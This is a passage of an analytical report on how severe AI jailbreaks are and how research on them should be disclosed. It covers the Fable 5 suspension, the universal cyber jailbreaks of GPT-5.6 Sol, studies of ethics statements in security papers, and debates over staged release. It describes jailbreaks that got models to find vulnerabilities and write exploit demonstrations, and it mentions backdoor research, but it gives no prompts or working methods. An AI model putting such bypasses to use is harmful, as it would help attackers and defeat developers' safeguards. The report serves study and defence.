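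The scale measures capability gain by comparing each model with the others on the market. If three companies' models can all find a certain flaw, bypassing any one of them counts as no gain, and each company can correctly say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing. Yet attackers would lose the ability to find the flaw with these models if all three companies fixed their safeguards. The scale suits a company deciding which report to handle first, but it is less suited to a government that wants to limit what the whole industry makes available.

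### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic's newest models were unavailable to most users for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Within days, Amazon researchers found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

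*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about the jailbreak that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

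Amazon has said much less publicly. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials with concerns that evening and the next morning.

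A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, and didn't explain the threat. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

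Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

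On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement.

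### How much the Fable 5 bypass added

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the capability gain shown in the report was zero, and the bypass would rate CJS-0 on the draft scale.

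The administration rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak wasn't serious. "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG [US government] believe," David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded in a passage quoted by New Kerala (2026). Sacks found the claim hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warnings about how dangerous Mythos was. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

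In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. In the answers S&P Global (2026) reports, he did not compare the model's capabilities with those of other models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules didn't require them to.

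The severity scale may be sound, but Anthropic had a clear reason to prefer a standard built on capability gain. The order had taken its newest models off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published a list of models without success rates or numbers of attempts. It first outlined the scale when it announced that the controls had ended, and the scale's most powerful rule would put Anthropic's own case at the lowest level.

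Anthropic's view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the model had done the kind of work that defenders need from AI. But Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

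The main question is whether to judge a bypass by what it has produced or by what it might produce. Anthropic's comparison is a fairly good measure of what the bypass has produced, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had used the same bypass to look for harder flaws. Anthropic itself says that the model underneath Fable 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other, so an official who feared that the bypass might reach those abilities would not have been reassured to learn that weaker models could find the easy flaws. Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only into the safety margin, which is a reasonable argument but relies on Anthropic's judgment of how narrow the bypass was.

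The repair's new classifier also blocked more ordinary coding and debugging. If the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair added very little security in exchange for those false alarms.

It's hard to tell whether Anthropic's argument or the new classifier persuaded the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick on "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models, where diversion means their ending up with military or intelligence services in countries such as China. The word "now" suggests that the government thought the risks had changed, which would fit a successful repair better than a decision that the bypass had never been serious.

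### Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

Soon afterwards, findings about an OpenAI model appeared more serious, but the government did not respond with export controls. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. The White House approved a wider release on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

OpenAI published a system card, or safety document, with the model. It included results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, "often developed within hours", according to the card as quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

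Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the card, adds that AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The jailbroken model also seemed to do about as well as usual on public tests of offensive hacking. This matters for capability gain because a jailbreak that made the model less capable would be much less useful to an attacker.

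| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bypass | Amazon researchers, after launch | AISI, with privileged access before launch |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal within cybersecurity |
| What it obtained | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration | Long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Developer's response | New classifier while the model was suspended | Fixes for the reported jailbreaks |
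| US government's response | Export controls for 18 days | Limited preview, then approval |

The Sol jailbreaks would clearly score higher than the Fable 5 bypass for breadth, but the comparison is less clear on the other axes. AISI had access that ordinary attackers lack, and it reported the jailbreaks privately, which lowers their discoverability. Their capability gain depends on how far Sol exceeded what other models could already do, which an attack success rate would not help to estimate.

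The government also seems to have cared more about the model than about the bypass. In June, an official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. An executive order of June 2 takes a similar approach. According to *Policy Pulse*, it gave agencies until August 1 to create a classified test to determine which models have enough cyber capability to fall under its voluntary review process. By that standard, a narrow bypass of a very capable model can cause more concern than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check how much capability it requires.

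Timing probably also mattered, since OpenAI learned of the jailbreaks early enough to change the safeguards before a public release. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, and that it used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

Fixing the reported jailbreaks doesn't show how hard it would be to find another. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated that model's safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Developing a new universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol also often took only hours.

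The time skilled testers need to find a bypass is a useful measure because it reflects how much effort an attacker would need. By that measure, Fable 5 did much better than Sol. Governments, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by the end of June. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the testers may have had different access and used different definitions of "universal".

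## What research papers say about their own risks

A cabinet secretary learned of the bypass of Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. Most findings about weak safeguards appear in academic papers instead, and the researchers who made them are the first, and sometimes the only, people to judge how dangerous they are. Many conferences now ask authors to put that judgment in writing.

### A survey of 80 papers

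Lent and colleagues asked whether people who study the security of language technology follow the norms of computer security. Researchers in that older field generally try to limit the harm their work could do. They also practice coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay.

Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for the word "security" together with terms for types of attack, such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They selected 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They checked each paper where authors usually discuss consequences, such as in an ethics section or the conclusion. If they found nothing there, they searched the whole text for words likely to appear in such a discussion.

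| What they looked for | Words they searched for last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of ethics | "ethic" | Absent from 41 of the 80 papers |
| Misuse | "use", "leverage", "malicious" | Mentioned in 37% |
| Dual use | The same words | Mentioned in none |
| Coordinated disclosure | "disclose", "contact", "company" and others | Declared in none |
| Public code | "code", "provide", "publish" | No usable code for 36% |

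The first result is fairly reliable, because even a few sentences in a conclusion counted as a discussion of ethics. The zero for dual use depends on how the term is defined. Under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, the 37% that mention misuse would count as discussing dual use.

It is more striking that none of the 80 papers declared coordinated disclosure. If they were a random sample, this would suggest that fewer than about 4% of such papers do. Some authors may have told a company without saying so, and many had no obvious company to tell, because they tested models they had trained themselves or old open ones such as Google's BERT. Others studied OpenAI's models, so they had a company to tell, but they didn't say clearly whether they had told it.

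The figure for code is harder to interpret because it includes broken links and empty repositories, and it doesn't separate authors who withheld code to prevent misuse from those who never got round to uploading it. Lent and colleagues treat missing code as a failing because attackers will find the time to rebuild a method, while defenders are often too busy to do so.

The survey covers its own field well. A later search found about 200 relevant papers at the main ACL conferences, and 70 of them were already in the sample. The survey is a weaker guide to jailbreak research because "jailbreak" was not one of its search terms and it left out preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears. Lent and colleagues fear that practice in preprints is substantially worse.

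The 80 papers also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Those on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, mentioned misuse most often. Claims that the work carried no risk were more common in papers on defenses, and some researchers called their defense impossible to misuse. But one team warned that attackers could study its defense to get around it.

### What Lent and colleagues recommend

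A general checklist is little help with these disagreements. Kaffee and colleagues proposed one that includes the question of whether anyone could use the research to manipulate people or oppress marginalized groups. Lent and colleagues point out that in security research the answer is typically yes, so the question doesn't help an author tell a risky project from a safe one.

Their own recommendations cover what researchers do as well as what they write. Researchers should consider the harm a study could cause, and the harm of not doing it, while still designing the experiments. They should contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. If the model is open, they should at least try to reach its developer or the site that hosts it. They should release code where appropriate and explain any decision not to.

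Lent and colleagues also want more security research on languages other than English, which 97% of the papers used. If a safeguard works less well in one language, anyone can exploit that weakness, even if they don't speak the language. But Lent and colleagues add that researchers should seek the consent of the communities concerned, especially small ones, and not treat their languages merely as test material.

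### How builders of attack tools justify their work

Authors are much more likely to mention ethics when their work is openly about attacking systems. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems, as penetration testers do. Authors mentioned ethical considerations for 13 of the 15 prototypes, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

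The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use language models. In 20% of cases, the authors argued that their prototype was not yet good enough for real use. A few authors wrote that attackers already use such models, or that similar tools already exist.

Some of these arguments don't fit the results in the same paper. Singer and colleagues reported that language models using their system fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated attacks and at least partly in 9. In their ethics section, they argued that the system's small set of attack capabilities limits the harm it could do. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the ethics section would probably underestimate the system.

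Of the 16 papers, 10 published full code, 3 published only example prompts, 2 offered code on request, and 1 provided neither code nor prompts. Both the teams that withheld code and those that published it cited established practice. Fang and colleagues wrote that security researchers traditionally describe a method without releasing the detailed steps. CyBench, a benchmark paper, published its code so that other scientists could check and extend the work.

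Happe and Cito favor openness. They think researchers should report specific flaws privately but can publish general tools, as the security industry has long done. They have a stake in the issue, since they wrote or co-wrote three of the 16 papers and released the code for all three.

### Ethics statements in 2026

Three papers from the summer of 2026 show some of the ways researchers currently discuss the risks of their own work, but they are too few to show how common each approach is. One paper presents a way of evaluating jailbreaks, another presents a defense, and the third is a survey.

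Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter judge, acknowledge that someone could adapt their method to improve jailbreaks. An attacker who can tell which attempts really worked can refine those and drop the rest. The researchers argue that without reliable evaluation nobody knows how vulnerable models are, and that this benefit outweighs the risk. They released the code and the dataset.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that checks incoming prompts for jailbreaks. The researchers released the defense, the test inputs and their results, but redacted harmful replies where they thought it necessary, so that reviewers could check the results without receiving reusable harmful instructions. They also concede that a clear account of where defenses fail may help attackers, a concern that most defense authors in the older survey did not raise.

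Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) review published attacks and defenses in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. They describe methods only in general terms and leave out harmful prompts, model outputs and attack code. They argue that the work they review is already public, and that a clear overview helps defenders more than it helps attackers willing to read several dozen papers.

None of the three ethics statements mentions notifying a company about the paper's own findings or explains why not. The most likely reason is that the attacks were already public. Huang and colleagues tested published jailbreak methods, and Yin and colleagues used public test collections. That is a reasonable basis for not notifying a company, though a company may know about a published method without knowing how well it works on its own model.

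Alotaibi and Ahmed advise researchers who build on their survey to consider contacting model providers before release, particularly if an attack works on commercial systems. They found that some authors release code openly while others delay releasing it, and they call for a more uniform norm but don't say what it should be.

### Why a compression paper can answer "not applicable"

Researchers who work on efficiency have less reason to think about misuse, and conference forms do little to prompt them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with their paper. One item covers safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", and another covers whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society.

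In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn long texts into much shorter sequences of new tokens. The model can then recover the text from those tokens or answer questions directly from them. The paper includes a completed checklist. They answered "not applicable" to the item on safeguards because they were not releasing a high-risk dataset or model, and "no" to the item on social effects because the paper is mainly about an efficient method.

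Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors don't need to point out that a generic training algorithm could help people make deepfakes faster. This exemption is sensible because almost any improvement in computing helps criminals a little, and readers would learn nothing from thousands of papers repeating that.

But under the same guidelines, authors should consider harms from a technology that is "being used as intended and functioning correctly". A compressor that shortens text accurately but also weakens refusal would fit that description, so the checklist covers the problem in principle. However, authors who have never measured refusal cannot know that the item applies to them.

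There is no evidence that this compressor weakens refusal. Li and colleagues tested it on reconstructing, continuing and summarizing texts and answering questions about them, which would not reveal a change in refusal. The question is still worth asking because the model reads something other than ordinary text, as in Nguyen and Lin's experiments.

### What ACL and USENIX Security require

ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), requires authors to state whether their paper discusses potential risks. Its guidance on dual use includes harm from technology that works as intended, from incorrect results, and from misuse, whether intentional or not. This scope is broader than the definitions that Kaffee and Lent and their colleagues use, and it clearly covers a compression method that accidentally weakens a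 model's refusals.

Authors can still answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify it, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. But the organizers reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to justify their answers or to say where the paper covers each relevant question, and they may do the same if the answers are incorrect or misleading. The main pressure on authors now comes from having their answers published. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025. The organizers hoped this would make authors think harder about their answers.

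USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences on computer security, made an ethics section mandatory for 2025 but has since partly relaxed the requirement. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that the rule surprised many authors and that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing.

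For 2026, USENIX required authors to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, believed their research and their plans for it were ethical, and had included an ethics appendix of up to one page. USENIX expected the appendix in the final version of an accepted paper to analyze the effects on stakeholders (everyone the work might affect) or justify a different approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors might need such a structure because their discussions of ethics often fall short. Perhaps they don't realize what their work could lead to.

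USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which sets the rules for the 2027 conference, makes the ethics appendix optional again, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection on ethical grounds. The organizers expect little ethical analysis from authors who use established methods and want to reserve detailed analysis for work with new or substantial risks.

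Authors must still include an appendix on open science that says how to obtain their code and data or explains why they can't provide them. The organizers accept the risk of helping attackers as a reason for keeping material private. Authors therefore have to explain withholding code but may not have to explain publishing it. This rule suits most security research, but for work that could weaken safeguards, publishing can need just as much explanation.

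### Whether statements change what researchers do

There is little direct evidence on what papers say about their own risks. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired conference committees. They conclude that security researchers seem to be becoming more aware of ethics but lack training. Interviewees complained that policies differ between conferences and change from year to year. Several warned that too many rules would lead authors to merely comply, for example by asking a language model to write the ethics section.

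Counting ethics statements can't show whether researchers' conduct has changed. Hantke and colleagues counted papers that mention ethics from 2000 onwards, but stopped at 2024 because USENIX Security then made an ethics discussion compulsory. Before that, authors who wrote about ethics had mostly chosen to do so, perhaps after a reviewer asked. A compulsory section shows only that the authors followed the rule.

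Another problem is that most authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper, which is too late to change the experiments, though their answers can still affect what they release. Even the effect on release is limited, because USENIX lets authors post a paper online and disclose flaws publicly during review. A paper that the conference rejects on ethical grounds may already have been available for months.

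Some rules seem likely to change what authors do, because complying requires something that others can check. When a paper's code can be public, USENIX accepts the paper only if the authors release the code, and a committee verifies the link. If authors say they told a company about a flaw on a certain date, the company can confirm or deny it. General assurances that benefits outweigh risks are much harder to check.

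For efficiency research, the equivalent would be to ask authors to report the refusal rate before and after applying their method. Nguyen and Lin did this with small open models, so the test need not take many resources. Authors would have to run the test to report both rates honestly, so they would learn of any drop before releasing the method.

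## Whether to publish, and how much to withhold

A researcher who has measured a drop in refusals or found a way past a classifier has to decide how much of the finding to publish. The current debate about this began in 2019, over a model that is very weak by today's standards.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, but OpenAI released only a paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did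 so at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI named this approach staged release, which means publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. A version with 355 million weights came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected research partners received the larger versions early.

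According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to OpenAI describing the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Security researchers use that term for coordinated disclosure, in which someone can fix the flaw and the details later become public. But no company could fix people's tendency to believe convincing text, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. EFF also complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but not the academics who might have studied its risks.

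In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that another organization could train the full model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding it would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, while many of the small groups that might help defend against it could not. Howard didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

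By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet released a model of the full size. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't show whether the delay worked, because OpenAI would have found the same if the model had been too weak to be worth misusing, or if people had misused it without anyone noticing.

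Withholding has since become much more common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes a TIME article on how leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

After the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an organization of companies, academics and other groups with an interest in AI. This work led to the Partnership's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes two recommendations to each of three audiences.

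| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report what the work contributes and why, what it might lead to, and how much computing it used; make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early, while plans can still change; commend researchers who point out harms |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged with the consequences; set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish |

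Conferences have two separate tasks, judging whether a discussion is thoughtful and deciding whether the work should appear at all, because a reviewer can do the first without the second. The amount of computing used matters because it indicates what an attacker would need to repeat the work.

The Partnership suggests that a paper's discussion of consequences should be proportional to its contribution, so a paper reporting a small advance can simply cite earlier work. This would spare readers many generic warnings, but it is a poor rule for research that weakens safeguards by accident. A slightly more efficient method of compressing models is a small advance, even if it removes half of a model's refusals. The Partnership concedes in the white paper that an incremental improvement can have large effects, and leaves such cases to the separate review.

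### Who gains from a publication

The Partnership's advice doesn't include a way to tell whether publishing a particular finding would do more harm than good. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for this, comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so research that makes misuse easier overall could still be worth publishing.

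How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument, which they often make, that another team would soon have published it. Every team could use the same excuse, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

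How much attackers gain from a paper also depends on whether they read it and can use it. They may not follow research at all, or they may need something the paper doesn't provide, such as expertise or equipment. But a paper written for defenders can help attackers, since a description of how a detector works may show how to avoid it.

The people who gain most from a published jailbreak are those skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what researchers release. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Fifty could find a certain jailbreak themselves, another 150 could reconstruct it from a general description, and the other 800 could use it only if someone gave them the finished prompt. Publishing the description would enable 150 more people to use the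 jailbreak and publishing the prompt would enable 950, so the choice of what to release can matter more than the choice of whether to publish.

How much defenders gain also depends on what they already know and what they can use. A warning helps them much less if they already suspected the problem. They need a fix as well, so Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many more people will work on one after publication, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

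### What doesn't carry over from computer security

Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice makes sense for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so they learn less from publication.

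Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A design for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, because it helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbors shelter from one.

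Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses AI misuse exploits are often hard to patch, more like flaws in physical locks than flaws in software, because they lie in ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, they exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detecting artificial speech would help only if someone monitored the calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which might well have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

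They were writing about the misuse of AI in general, and their argument doesn't fit every flaw in safeguards. A jailbreak of a hosted model, which people can use only through the company's own service, resembles a software flaw in that one company controls the model and can change its safeguards for every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

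But the fix is seldom as complete as a software patch. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's models, often within hours, although OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported. The custom of telling the maker first therefore works well for hosted models, but publishing full details after the patch works less well, because a slightly altered version of the old attack may still succeed.

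### The arguments over openness

Supporters of openness often say that attackers already know what a publication would reveal, or could easily find out. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers makes this argument for releasing Grover, a 2019 model that writes and detects fake news. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so Zellers expected serious adversaries to build a bigger model instead of using Grover.

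Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They add that many people who could not have come up with an idea themselves can reproduce it from a paper. For example, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show how easy it was, but only after OpenAI had described the model.

This reply is stronger for jailbreaks than for GPT-2, because a ready-made prompt requires no skill or computing budget. Supporters of openness can answer that the most capable attackers do the most damage, and that a novice may not be able to act on a dangerous answer. That seems right for a complicated cyberattack, but not for a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, which a novice can send as soon as the model writes it.

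A better argument for openness is that defenders need tests they can repeat. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and Zellers argued that researchers needed the model to study such defenses properly. Some jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts for a similar reason. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) object in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can raise a model's score by training it on published prompts, without making it more robust.

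Secret tests avoid that problem, but outsiders then have to trust the results. Outside checks already appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team for its main claim. One person coded all ten papers, so the result is only a rough indication. Withholding material would make such checks even harder.

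Secrecy can also create false confidence. If researchers report flaws only in private, customers cannot tell a well-protected model from one whose weaknesses nobody has made public. Partnership on AI warns that a company might also describe a policy as responsible when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Supporters of restraint can reply that researchers could announce a flaw and its severity without explaining the method. But Howard observes that in technology the hard part is often showing that a problem can be solved at all, so attackers would learn from even that announcement that a search is worth their time.

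The main argument for restraint is that publication can't be undone. Researchers who withhold a prompt or a model's weights can release them later, but they can't recall them once thousands of people have copied them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's caution as the only sustainable way to do AI research. EFF disagreed in the case of GPT-2, arguing that the danger would grow during any delay because powerful groups would copy the model while the public remained ignorant.

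Much of this disagreement is about what happens during the delay. If a company is repairing its safeguards, a few months of silence can prevent a lot of harm. If nobody is working on a defense, silence achieves little unless nobody can repair the flaw. Publishing the details of an unrepairable flaw gives attackers a tool and gives defenders little beyond a warning, which they could have had without the details.

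### Options between full release and silence

Authors can usually release the main idea, the data, the code and the model separately, at different times or to different people, rather than publish everything or nothing. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What others can reproduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nothing at first, everything later | Someone else may find or exploit the flaw in the meantime |
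| Redaction | The analysis, but not the attack itself | Skilled readers may fill in what is missing |
| Summary only | Almost nothing | Readers must take the result on trust |
| Access for vetted researchers | Everything, but only for those approved | Vetting is slow and can be unfair |
| Release alongside a defense | Everything | The defense may be weak, or may teach attackers how to evade it |

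A delay can end on a fixed date or after an event such as a repair or another team's publication. A date set in advance would address EFF's complaint that OpenAI's plan had no end. Because authors can lose credit for a discovery during a delay, the Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents but can later prove that the text existed when the hash was published. Delay can also prevent replication, since nobody can repeat the original test if the company has changed or retired the model by the time the details appear.

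Redaction works only if researchers judge correctly which parts are dangerous. The Partnership describes a hypothetical organization that publishes the parts it considers safe, and a student uses them to reconstruct the rest. Redaction alone also does nothing for defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a study of 54 papers on AI hacking agents, found no other concrete countermeasure in the 27 that withheld code or prompts.

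Giving vetted researchers access preserves more of the scientific value. The Grover team gave its largest model to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Zellers called the process far from ideal, because checking each applicant took time and the team had set the rules on its own. Another team might have chosen different ones.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it also released a detector for the model's text as a defense. The detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The company also acknowledged that anyone with the detector could use it to practice evading detection.

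### Two sets of rules from 2026

The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026 by a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, combines several of these options. Maple and colleagues tested eight downloadable models with known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain harmful requests to 18.7% under attack. They published their scoring rules, an overall result for each model, and results for each type of harm averaged across the models. They reserve the prompts, the attack code and the names of the specific attacks for authorized auditors and researchers.

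Because a published result cannot be withdrawn, Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. They examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, because such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised them that results for each model would help organizations that respond to this abuse, and the researchers plan to publish those results once they can include margins of error.

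Withholding the prompts and replies makes the paper's findings harder to reproduce. For example, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Those models may have been robust, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the automatic judge may have made mistakes. Readers can't investigate these explanations without the prompts and replies. The only outside review mentioned so far was of the attack code, and a member of the consortium carried it out.

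*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026, is more concerned with who decides. It sets out four levels of disclosure, which are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. To restrict anything, the lead researcher would need the agreement of a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert in the subject. The committee would have to record

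- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider.

A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half of its members new to the case, would review it.

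Naming the people responsible is probably the most useful part of this proposal, since it would make it harder to withhold material for commercial reasons and call it safety. But the proposal puts the burden of proof entirely on those who want to restrict publication. A restriction can be refused because its record is incomplete, while researchers can publish a working attack without going to a committee. Maple and colleagues explicitly reject complete openness as a default, which seems safer for work on jailbreaks because a prompt withheld by mistake can still be published later.

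### Three hypothetical findings

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the case for publishing depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose a team finds that its new compression method halves a model's refusals. Attackers gain little from the paper, because anyone who sends an ordinary harmful request to an affected product will discover the weakness without it, and attackers who run their own models have easier ways to remove refusals. Developers gain much more, since they probably don't know about the problem and can test for it or choose another method.

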